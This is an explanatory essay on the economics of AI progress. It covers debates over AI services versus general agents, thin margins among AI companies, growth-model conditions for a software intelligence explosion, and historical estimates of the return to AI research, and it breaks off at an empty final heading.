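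But the forces that limit companies may not limit AI. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Wei Dai argues that companies stop growing partly because coordination costs rise faster than the number of staff. People have to monitor one another, bargain, and guard against colleagues with different aims. A company staffed by copies of one AI, all loyal to the chief executive, would avoid most of these costs and could grow much larger.

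Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. The manager of a local café knows things that head office doesn't, such as what the neighbourhood likes to eat, which is a reason to let the manager decide. That reason weakens if AI turns the knowledge into data that head office can use. In their model, central ownership is certain to be better when $\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$, where $\lambda$ is the factor by which the value of a manager's extra effort rises when head office directs all the cafés together, and $\alpha$ is the share of that effort's value the manager could realise alone. If a manager could realise a fifth of it alone, this condition is met when coordination raises the value of the effort by more than 60%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and more concentrated industries, although they also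 discuss forces that favour local control.

### Services that merge

In *Comments on CAIS*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo accepts that AI services may replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that surpasses people at nearly everything. But he expects the first strongly superhuman general system to be more like one agent with open-ended goals. Many jobs don't divide neatly. To write his comments, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he doesn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. People also use the same mental abilities for most of their work, so if many services need those abilities, building them into one system would probably be cheaper.

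Ngo also expects companies to remove people from the process. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy, or on how another AI carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The company would then be a set of linked services that together pursue something like shareholder value. Rohin Shah, another critic whom Hanson quotes, notes that in vision and language, systems trained as a whole had outperformed systems that people assembled from parts.

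If Ngo and Shah are right, services would perform worse if kept separate, but competition would push companies to merge them, so the separation wouldn't slow AI for long. Human checks between services could slow it for longer. Peter McCluskey, a third critic, guesses that having people approve each subtask might delay a cure for cancer by hours or perhaps months. The same delay matters more when the work itself is fast. A week of checks adds only 2% to a round of AI research that takes a year, but it doubles the length of a round that takes a week. Drexler answers that people can supervise AI research from outside its core loop, and need to be more closely involved only when someone applies the results to the world.

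### One general model, many jobs

Drexler and his critics were writing before companies sold general-purpose language models. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that these models had changed the economics of automation. He had the impression from Drexler's report that developers would train a separate system for each task, starting with the cheapest, so automation would spread gradually. If each task cost $1 trillion to automate, a hundred tasks would cost $100 trillion. But if a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, while all hundred cost only about $1.1 trillion. Automation would then go from almost nothing to almost everything quite quickly, which is the kind of lump Hanson considers unlikely.

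The example probably exaggerates the jump, because generality is a matter of degree. Barnett acknowledges this. He guesses that a model able to automate nearly everything might need between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training compute as one barely able to automate a few valuable tasks. At the low end of that range, he expects a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, which is based on the growth of world output.

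Drexler reviewed his forecasts the same year, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but instead one model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. General agents looked easier to build than he had thought, and he conceded that models like this weaken, but don't defeat, his argument that putting so many abilities into one system would be too complicated.

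Other parts of the 2019 picture have held up better. Customers still mostly give AI bounded jobs. Developers still do most of the training centrally and then release a finished version, so a system can use its skills without learning new ones on the job. AI also helps build better AI without any system rewriting itself, for example by producing training data for the next model. Companies adapt general models to particular jobs, and smaller models are often cheaper for simple jobs.

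Barnett also expected that only a few companies could afford the best general models. But high costs don't guarantee a long lead. Ramez Naam, in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong* (2026), puts the best models that anyone can download about three months behind the best private ones. Hanson may therefore have been right that no company would get far ahead, even though one kind of system now does so many jobs.

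A lead of a few months can become more valuable as progress speeds up. If AI doubles in efficiency every year, a three-month lead makes the leader's system about 1.19 times as efficient as its rival's. If AI doubles in efficiency every three months, the same lead makes it twice as efficient. The gap between close competitors could therefore grow during a fast takeoff, even if rivals copy each advance as promptly as before.

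### What one more genius is worth

A general model can also run as many copies at the same time. *What fully automated firms will look like* points out that once a company has an AI as good as a leading engineer, "the marginal copy costs pennies". In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) offer a way to calculate what that extra copy is worth.

Imagine that doctors know the right dose of a drug for a typical adult. Every other kind of patient is a question at some distance $d$ from that known answer. The typical adult is in the middle of the range, so $d$ runs from 0 to ½. A routine worker, such as a junior doctor, estimates each dose from the one already known. Uncertainty grows in proportion to distance, so the routine worker's answer is worth

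$$V_R = 1 - \frac{d}{q}$$

where $q$ is the distance at which guessing becomes no better than doing nothing. Beyond $q$ the routine worker doesn't answer, and the value is zero. A genius can work out the exact dose for any patient, but the effort rises with the square of the distance. After subtracting that effort, the genius's answer is worth

$$V_G = 1 - \eta d^2$$

where $\eta$ measures how costly it is to create new knowledge. The table uses $q = ¼$ and $\eta = 2$.

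| Distance from the known answer | Value from a routine worker | Value from a genius | Gain from using the genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| ⅛ | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| ¼ | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| ⅜ | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| ½ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A manager with few geniuses should send them wherever they add the most. Here that is at a distance of ¼, just where the routine worker gives up. Closer in, the routine worker does nearly as well, and further out, the genius has to work harder. (If new knowledge is costly enough, the best place for a genius is somewhat closer to the known answer.)

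This gives the value of one more unit of rented genius. The first unit is used on the question where it adds the most value, 0.88. Once geniuses handle half of all questions, the next unit adds 0.64. At 90%, the next adds about 0.2, and the last adds nothing. The return to quantity therefore falls to zero, even though every genius is equally capable.

The return to quality also falls. If geniuses answer every question, the average answer is worth $1 - \eta/12$, where $\eta$ is the cost of new knowledge. Halving $\eta$ from 2 to 1 raises this value from 0.83 to 0.92, but halving it again raises it only to 0.96.

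Agrawal and colleagues then add an effectively unlimited supply of AI geniuses, which may be less efficient than human ones. At first, organisations don't reassign their routine workers. AI takes over moderately hard questions and questions that nobody had been free to answer, while human geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge. Later, managers give AI the routine questions as well. AI completely displaces routine workers if its cost parameter is at most $1/q^2$, which is 16 in this example.

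Cheap genius makes more questions worth asking. While genius is scarce, a hospital shouldn't use it for an unusual patient if another patient would benefit more, but once it is abundant, the hospital can answer any question whose answer is worth more than the effort of finding it.

These diminishing returns depend heavily on the assumptions that the range of questions is fixed and that a genius's discoveries are "ephemeral", meaning each one answers a single question and doesn't help with the next. Agrawal and colleagues adapted their model from Carnehl and Schneider (2021). That paper, *A Quest for Knowledge*, makes neither assumption. In its model, the range of questions is unlimited and every discovery remains available.

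Suppose someone in that model discovers an answer a distance $X$ beyond the edge of what people know. Everyone can now make better guesses about the questions in between, and for $X$ up to $4q$ this is worth

$$X - \frac{X^2}{6q}$$

The gain is largest when $X = 3q$. A closer discovery helps answer fewer new questions, while a more distant one leaves the questions in between too uncertain. If each discovery is made $3q$ beyond the last, the hundredth adds as much as the first and is no harder to find.

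AI research is more like this second model, because a better training method stays useful after someone finds it. But returns would diminish again if each new method took more work to find than the last, and we can't tell from either model whether that happens.

### Finding work for it

Even if worthwhile questions never run out, someone has to turn them into jobs that an AI can do. The economist Luis Garicano, commenting on *Genius on Demand* in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), calls the cost of doing this the packaging cost. It covers specifying the job, supplying the data and checking the result. Suppose solving a problem is worth $100 and an AI succeeds 80% of the time, so an attempt is worth $80 on average. If packaging costs $30, businesses will keep creating jobs until they have used all the available computing, and its owners can charge $50 per attempt. If packaging costs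 $90, nobody creates new jobs. Once there is more computing than the existing jobs need, the price of computing falls to zero, at least when the AI needs no human help.

In this example, raising the success rate from 80% to 90% increases the value of each attempt by 12.5%, from $80 to $90, but increases the rental price by 20%, from $50 to $60. Better AI could thus bring a larger percentage gain to the owner of scarce computing than to the value of the work. If packaging cost $90, the same improvement would bring the owner nothing.

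In a later essay, which Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarises, Agrawal and Gans expect much of the new ability to go unused at first, because organisations can't test the AI's proposals quickly enough. Over time, cheaper answers should make it worthwhile to tackle problems that were too difficult or too small before. A customer's experience in the first year may therefore understate what more intelligence is worth once the customer has reorganised around it.

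### Thin margins and the race to lead

A customer can benefit greatly from an AI service while the seller earns very little. Suppose an answer is worth 50 cents to a customer and costs 2 cents to produce. A company with no close rival might charge 10 cents and keep 8. If rivals match its model, perhaps by training cheaper models on its answers, competition could push the price down towards 2 cents. The customer's gain would then rise from 40 cents to nearly 48, and the seller's profit would almost disappear.

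Epoch AI, a research group, describes a version of this problem in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026). It estimates that OpenAI earned a decent margin on running its models, but probably almost nothing after paying for staff and marketing, even before research costs. GPT-5 probably didn't lead for long enough to earn back its development costs, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook it within three months. Epoch AI compares leading models to infrastructure that loses value very quickly.

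Copying doesn't remove every advantage. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes that customers build prompts, safeguards and working routines around a particular model, which makes switching harder. Even rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can change which model does best. Customers still pay more for some models than others. In a 2026 discussion of *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, commenters compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, at $25 per million output tokens, with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at $3.48 without its temporary discount.

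Thin margins could slow AI by making investment in it unprofitable. Suppose a new model costs $3 billion to develop and would earn $400 million a month above its running costs until rivals catch up. With a twelve-month lead, it earns $4.8 billion, more than enough to recover the development cost, but with a three-month lead it earns only $1.2 billion, and investors should refuse to fund it. If enough investors refused, companies would have less money for the computing that recent progress has depended on.

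But thin margins can also push companies to move faster. For example, a monopolist whose current model earns $300 million a month gains only $100 million a month from a new model that earns $400 million, or $1.2 billion over a year. A company in a crowded market may earn nothing from its current model because its competitors have equally good ones. The new model then adds the full $400 million a month while it is in the lead, so the company gains the same $1.2 billion in three months. If it expects a six-month lead, it has a stronger incentive to move fast than the monopolist does.

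Competition speeds up investment if a company's lead lasts long enough to pay for it, and slows it if rivals copy too quickly. Companies may also accept losses now because they hope to face fewer rivals later. That hope can sustain a race for years, but only while investors share it. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, find fierce competition among AI developers now, but also economies of scale that could concentrate the market.

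A slowdown in progress could make the problem worse for sellers. If the best model barely improves for a year, cheaper rivals have time to match it, and companies have to compete on price. That leaves them less money to restart progress, unless a better model benefits them in ways besides sales. An AI company can use the model in its own research, where the model's value doesn't depend on what customers would pay.

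## Growth models and the condition for acceleration

When an AI company uses its own models for research, its research workforce grows as the models improve. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the remaining problems get harder, and slows if it doesn't. Economists already had an equation for this, written to describe research by people.

### Researchers and ideas

Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with twice as many researchers should grow about twice as fast. Charles Jones argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that the record of industrial countries contradicts this. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, but productivity growth had not sped up. In Jones's modified model, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows,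 not on how many there are.

Applied to AI, the equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $A$ is the efficiency of AI, $R$ is research input (such as the number of researchers), and $\delta$ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent $\lambda$ measures duplicated effort. If $\lambda = 0.6$, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them end up running the same experiments. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta = 0.5$, then once efficiency has doubled, the same researchers raise it by a monthly percentage that is 29% smaller than before.

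Ideas can get harder to find in two ways. When $\beta$ is above 1, each researcher adds less to $A$ as $A$ grows. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) illustrates this with a pond stocked with 100 fish, where every catch makes the next fish harder to find. When $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries make later researchers more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders, but not by enough to keep each researcher's percentage gain from shrinking.

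Suppose a company has a fixed human staff, $\beta$ is 0.5, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 6 months. Each doubling then takes 41% longer than the one before, and ten doublings (an improvement of about a thousandfold) take 37 years. The company can avoid this slowdown by hiring. If its research input doubles every year and $\lambda$ is 0.6, efficiency eventually doubles $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$ times a year. When research input grows steadily, the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is the return to research, $r$.

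### When AI does the research

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing. If AI becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ grows in proportion to $A$. Putting $A$ in place of $R$ and dividing both sides by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

This rate rises with $A$ if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, that is, if $r$ is greater than 1. If $r$ is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially, with every doubling taking equally long. If $r$ is below 1, growth slows.

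A toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the same result without calculus. It begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes 3 papers, which two researchers finish in 1.5 months. The doublings keep getting shorter, and efficiency would reach infinity after eight months.

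Returns diminish in both cases, because each doubling takes more papers than the last. Progress accelerates in the second case because the number of researchers doubles while the number of papers required rises by only half. So even if each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last, that does not rule out an intelligence explosion. In this toy model, ruling it out would require showing that each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last.

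No real system reaches infinite efficiency. Forethought expects $r$ to fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of what a fixed amount of hardware can do.

The equation could also be wrong. Forethought supports it partly by analogy with transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell by a fairly steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production over several decades. But manufacturers learn partly from production rather than research. Forethought considers the form of the equation one of the assumptions that could overturn its analysis if mistaken.

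### Ten doublings

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 6 months. Each later doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. The table gives the total number of months for three values of $\beta$.

| Doublings | Improvement in efficiency | $\beta = 0.5$ ($r = 1.2$) | $\beta = 0.6$ ($r = 1$) | $\beta = 0.75$ ($r = 0.8$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 6 | 6 | 6 |
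| 3 | 8-fold | 17 | 18 | 20 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 26 | 30 | 37 |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 45 | 60 | 100 |
| 20 | about 1 million-fold | 67 | 120 | 383 |
| 30 | about 1 billion-fold | 78 | 180 | 1,184 |

With $\beta$ at 0.5, ten doublings take 45 months, compared with 37 years for the fixed human staff. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the growing number of researchers.

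In the first year, it would be hard to tell whether $r$ was above or below 1, because efficiency would grow 4.2-fold if $r$ were 1.2, 4-fold if it were 1, and 3.7-fold if it were 0.8. But if $r$ were 1.2, efficiency would go to infinity after about seven and a half years, whereas if it were 0.8, thirty doublings would take almost a century.

Crossing the threshold makes even less difference at first if $r$ is close to 1. Ten doublings take 58 months if $r$ is 1.02 and 62 months if it is 0.98. When $r$ is 1.02, an explosion does eventually follow, but it takes sixty years; when $r$ is 0.98, there is none.

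For the first few years, the starting pace can matter more than $r$. Suppose one company has an $r$ of 0.8 and doubles its AI's efficiency in the first 3 months, while a rival has an $r$ of 1.2 but needs 6 months for its first doubling. The first company reaches each of the first eight doublings sooner, and by the eighth its AI is 256 times as efficient as at the start. In an example from Forethought, $r$ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency grows about 30-fold in under a year even though each doubling takes longer than the last.

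How quickly progress speeds up or slows down also depends on how much effort is duplicated. If none were ($\lambda = 1$), ten doublings would take 38 months with $r$ at 1.2 and 148 months with $r$ at 0.8, instead of 45 and 100. For a given $r$, duplicated effort therefore makes progress speed up more gradually when $r$ is above 1 and slow down more gradually when $r$ is below 1.

### Work that still needs people

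In the models so far, research is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. But research consists of different tasks, and a team that can write any program overnight still needs someone to decide which program is worth writing.

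Economists often combine different tasks with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For $n$ equally important tasks, with $x_i$ units of work going into task $i$, total research is

$$R = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how well extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. If $\sigma$ is very large, the tasks are nearly interchangeable, like two brands of petrol. If it is close to zero, extra work on one task is nearly useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. When $\sigma$ is between 0 and 1, extra work on one task helps somewhat, but no amount of it can replace a task that nobody does.

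When $\sigma$ is 0.5, the formula works like average speed on a road trip. If a driver covers nine tenths of the distance at a thousand times the usual speed and the last tenth at the usual speed, the trip still takes about a tenth of the usual time. Similarly, if AI does a thousand times as much work on nine of ten research tasks while people do as much as before on the tenth, research speeds up only about tenfold.

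People can also move to the task that AI can't do. If ten researchers used to divide their time equally among ten tasks, all ten can now work on the last one, which gets ten times as much work as before. In the example, this raises the maximum speed-up from 10 to 100. In general, if AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks and there are $L$ human researchers, research can never exceed

$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

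however much AI labour there is. The next table uses Tadepalli's formula for the best division of work between people and AI, with $\sigma$ at 0.5. It compares total research with what the human staff could do alone. AI labour is measured in human researchers, so "10 times" means that the AI can do as much work as ten times the human staff.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the staff | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
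|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, increasing AI labour from 10 to 1,000 times the human staff adds almost nothing, because people can't keep up with the other half. If AI labour stays at 10 times the staff, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% also adds nothing, because the AI workers can do more jobs but their number hasn't grown.

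As AI labour grows, research depends increasingly on the tasks that only humans can do. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks. When AI labour is 10 times the human staff, 1% more AI labour raises research by 0.89%, while 1% more human labour raises it by only 0.11%. When AI labour is 1,000 times the staff, those figures are 0.07% and 0.93%. This is a Baumol effect, in which the work that improves slowly takes up a growing share of total cost. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied the same problem in a model of the whole economy. According to Tadepalli, this effect is why they emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

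Tasks that AI cannot do can end an acceleration very early. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, there would be an explosion if AI did every task. But if AI never gets past 90% of the tasks and the human staff is fixed, progress accelerates only while AI labour is between 5 and 16 times the staff, which is less than two doublings of efficiency. Below that range, AI contributes too little for its growth to accelerate progress, and above it the human tasks become the bottleneck. AI then keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

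### Why efficiency and automation must both improve

In reality, the share of tasks AI can do changes. Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, models both this share and AI's efficiency as rising with $A$, the general level of AI technology. A 1% rise in $A$ increases the work AI does per unit of computing by $\eta$% and shrinks the share of tasks that still need people by $\mu$%.

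Two limits then apply to research. It can't exceed the total labour of people and AI, which in the long run grows like $A^{\eta}$ because the amount of computing is fixed. It also can't exceed the maximum set by the human tasks, which grows like $A^{\mu/(1-\sigma)}$. In the long run, research grows as fast as the lower of these limits. Putting each limit into Jones's equation gives two returns:

$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} \qquad\qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}$$

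The efficiency return, $r_E$, is the $r$ of the simple model when $\eta$ is 1. The capability return, $r_C$, measures how fast automation raises the limit that people impose. A software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating while computing and human staff stay fixed, occurs only if both returns are above 1. The smaller return determines how strongly progress accelerates in the long run.

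For example, with $\lambda = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\eta = 1$, the efficiency return is 1.2. The capability return also exceeds 1 only if $\mu$ is above about 0.42, so whenever efficiency doubles, AI must take over at least a quarter of the work that still needs people. If it takes over only a tenth, the work left to people eventually limits research, and growth slows. If it takes over three quarters, the capability return rises to 4.8. This barely helps in the long run, because the efficiency return is still 1.2 and the company has too few AI workers to take full advantage of the automation.

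More automation can't replace better efficiency. In Jones's original model, a fixed number of researchers can't sustain exponential growth when ideas get harder to find, and the same applies if the researchers are AI systems. Better efficiency increases the number of AI researchers, as population growth increases the number of human ones. But it can't replace automation either, because it doesn't help with tasks that AI can't do.

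In the model, an explosion doesn't require full automation. People always keep some share of the tasks, but progress can still accelerate if that share shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli assumes that each 1% improvement in the technology shrinks the share by the same percentage, however little human work is left. This seems doubtful, because the last remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate, or may be ones that people refuse to hand over, such as final approval of a risky training run.

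If people kept 1% of the tasks forever, acceleration would eventually stop, but research could grow a great deal first. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, AI could raise research to at most 10,000 times what the human staff could do alone. With $\sigma$ close to zero, the maximum would be only 100 times.

The model also treats better work on a task as equivalent to more work on it. An AI that starts writing code twice as valuable counts as two copies of the old AI. The objection about students and Radford therefore applies again within each task, though Tadepalli finds the assumption easier to accept there. It is probably least convincing for choosing research directions, where one good suggestion may be worth more than a thousand mediocre ones. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by AI with better research judgement than any person's. It also leaves out the need for computing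 to run experiments, which could make an explosion less likely. When Tadepalli fits the model to recent data, the efficiency return is close to the threshold of 1.

### A product of three elasticities

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. It focuses on how strongly each step responds to the one before it, rather than modelling individual tasks. An elasticity measures each response as the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

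Let $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ be the elasticity of AI capabilities $C$ to algorithmic efficiency $A$, and let $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ be the elasticity of research effort $R$ to capabilities. A 1% gain in efficiency then affects the rate of new improvements in two ways. It changes the rate directly by $(1-\beta)$%, as in Jones's equation, and it also adds $\lambda \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A}$ per cent through more capable AI. Progress accelerates if these effects add up to more than 1%:

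$$(1-\beta) + \lambda\,\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Subtracting $1-\beta$ from both sides and dividing by $\beta$ gives the condition as a product:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Progress accelerates if three elasticities multiply to more than 1: that of efficiency with respect to research effort ($r$), that of capabilities with respect to efficiency, and that of research effort with respect to capabilities. In the simple model, research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, so the last two multiply to 1 and only $r$ matters. In practice they could multiply to less. Suppose $r$ is 1.2, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 2%, and a 1% gain in capabilities raises research effort by 0.3%. The product of all three is 0.72, so progress fades if nothing else grows. If a 1% gain in capabilities later raises research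 effort by 0.5%, the product is 1.2, and progress accelerates without any change in $r$.

This approach avoids part of the problem that intelligence has no natural unit. If we switch to a scale on which every percentage gain in capabilities is twice as large, the measured effect of efficiency on capabilities doubles, but the measured effect of each percentage gain in capabilities on research halves, so the product stays the same.

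The response of research effort to capabilities is the hardest of the three to measure. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating it from spending. They treat AI labour as $C^{\gamma}K$, where $K$ is the computing that runs AI researchers and $\gamma$ compares the return to quality with the return to quantity. If $\gamma$ is 1, making the AI 1% more capable is as useful as running 1% more copies. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, then

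$$\varepsilon_{R,C} = \gamma S_K$$

where $S_K$ is the share of the research budget that goes on running AI researchers. With $\gamma$ at 1 and a share of 10%, a 1% gain in capabilities adds 0.1% to research effort. If the share rises to 50%, the same gain adds 0.5%.

A low share could therefore mean that a company has only begun to use AI in its research, or that AI labour has become so plentiful and cheap that most of the money goes on scarcer things, such as human judgement or computing for experiments. In the earlier example where AI could do 90% of the tasks, AI's share would fall from 89% to 7% as its labour grew from 10 to 1,000 times the human staff. So the trend in the share is more informative than its level at one time, especially alongside a measure of how much AI labour the company uses.

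### Spurts, and algorithms that need bigger computers

We can tell from the product whether progress is accelerating now, but its terms can change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of AI development than others, and this unevenness could cause a temporary "growth spurt".

Suppose training a model uses 100 units of computing, divided equally between two necessary processes, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. The first time they halve the computing it uses, the total falls from 100 to 75, and overall efficiency rises by 33%. A second halving raises overall efficiency by 20%, and a third by 11%. No matter how good the AI becomes at improving this process, the total can't fall below 50. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double its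 speed.

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite research which found that past improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. They illustrate the extreme case with the formula

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $T$ is training compute. If $T$ stays at 100, improving algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capabilities, but improving them from 100 to 200 adds nothing. An AI company with a fixed amount of computing could then make one discovery after another without getting a better model.

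The past pattern doesn't prove that algorithms have to work this way. Computing grew quickly while researchers were making these discoveries, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best on larger computers. Researchers with a fixed amount of computing might look for different methods, and nobody has yet had a strong reason to find out how many of those exist.

### Sales that pay for more computing

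The models so far hold compute fixed, but an AI company can use the revenue from its service to buy more. Cunningham and colleagues add this to their condition, so that progress accelerates if three effects add up to more than 1. The first is the product of three elasticities. The second comes from spending revenue on more training compute and data, and the third from spending it on more compute to run experiments and AI researchers.

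Suppose the product is 0.8, so progress from software alone would slow down. If the revenue that pays for training compute and data contributes 0.15, and the revenue that pays for research computing contributes 0.1, the total is 1.05, and progress accelerates. The seller's returns therefore affect the speed of AI progress even if no customer uses the service for AI research. Thin margins would shrink those contributions, and the total could fall below 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic effects to work more slowly than the software loop. A company can install a better algorithm on its existing chips almost at once, but it has to earn or raise the money for new chips and then wait for someone to build them.

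## Historical estimates of the return to AI research

In the growth models, whether self-improving AI speeds up or fades depends largely on *r*, the return to research. Economists estimate *r* from past progress by dividing the rate at which a technology improved by the rate at which research on it grew over the same period. For example, if AI's efficiency doubled every 8 months while research input doubled every 12, efficiency doubled 1.5 times for each doubling of research, so *r* was 1.5.

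This ratio matches the *r* in Jones's equation only if both growth rates have been steady for some time. If a company tripled its research staff last month, the ratio will be misleadingly low because the new researchers have hardly had time to discover anything.

### What to count as research

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors applied this method to industries from agriculture to semiconductors and found that they needed more and more research to keep improving at the same rate. Even so, *r* can be far above 1. Forethought cites Tom Davidson's estimates of *r* for computing hardware, which are about 7 over the long run and about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, though both may be somewhat too high. If *r* is 7, each halving in the cost of computing takes about 10% more research than the one before.

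The main difficulty is finding a measure of research that matches the progress. Bloom and his co-authors wanted to study the falling price of light, but it fell because of better generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they couldn't tell whose research to count. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe the same difficulty with chess programs. Researchers could count the people working on the best programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a new field the narrow group starts small and often grows much faster than the broad one, so counting only the narrow group gives a lower estimate of *r*.

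Erdil and colleagues also raise a more basic problem. A good measure of research should at least help explain when progress sped up or slowed down. Often no available measure does, and Jones's equation fits about as well if we assume research has no effect. When two things both grow smoothly, dividing one growth rate by the other can give a very precise number whether or not one causes the other.

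### Estimates from 0.8 to 4

Erdil and colleagues estimate that *r* is 0.83 for computer chess. They traced the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024, including one large jump in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research by the number of published papers and got higher figures for language models and computer vision. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, compared several fields and settled on a range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, started from an estimate for computer vision and adjusted it for conditions after AI takes over the research.

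| Source | Data | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Forethought | Several kinds of software | none given | 1–4 |

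The chess range is a 95% interval that Tadepalli calculated from the published standard error, Ho and Whitfill's ranges are 90% intervals, and the last two are judgements.

Part of the disagreement comes from how research is measured. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a standard component of language models that owes much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. On that measure, research input doubled about every 7.2 months and efficiency about every 7.6, so *r* was about 0.96, roughly half the estimate from papers. A broader count can instead raise the estimate. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year. Dividing Tadepalli's own estimate of efficiency growth by that rate would make *r* more than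 4.

The estimates also differ in what they count as progress. Forethought collected figures for *r* based on efficiency alone, which ranged from 0.8 for chess to a very rough 4 for algorithms in general. It said that *r* might double if progress also included AI doing things that older AI couldn't do at all, and might double again if it included techniques applied after the main training run. But those figures come from years when researchers had more and more computing for experiments. To estimate *r* with computing held fixed, Forethought lowered its range to about 0.5 to 2.

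Davidson and Houlden set out their adjustments one by one, so it is possible to see how much of the final figure is measurement.

| Step | *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate for the efficiency of training computer vision systems | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques add further gains | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
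| Researchers can no longer find easy gains at ever larger scales | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Only the first row is a direct estimate of *r*. The next two steps nearly triple it, and the last three reduce the result by more than two thirds. Some steps are based on evidence. Davidson and Houlden chose a factor of 2 for the first doubling because small machine learning experiments suggested about 1.7 and studies of human productivity about 2.5. But with this many adjustments, a few reasonable changes could put *r* above or below 1, and their range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes both possibilities.

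### Tadepalli's two returns

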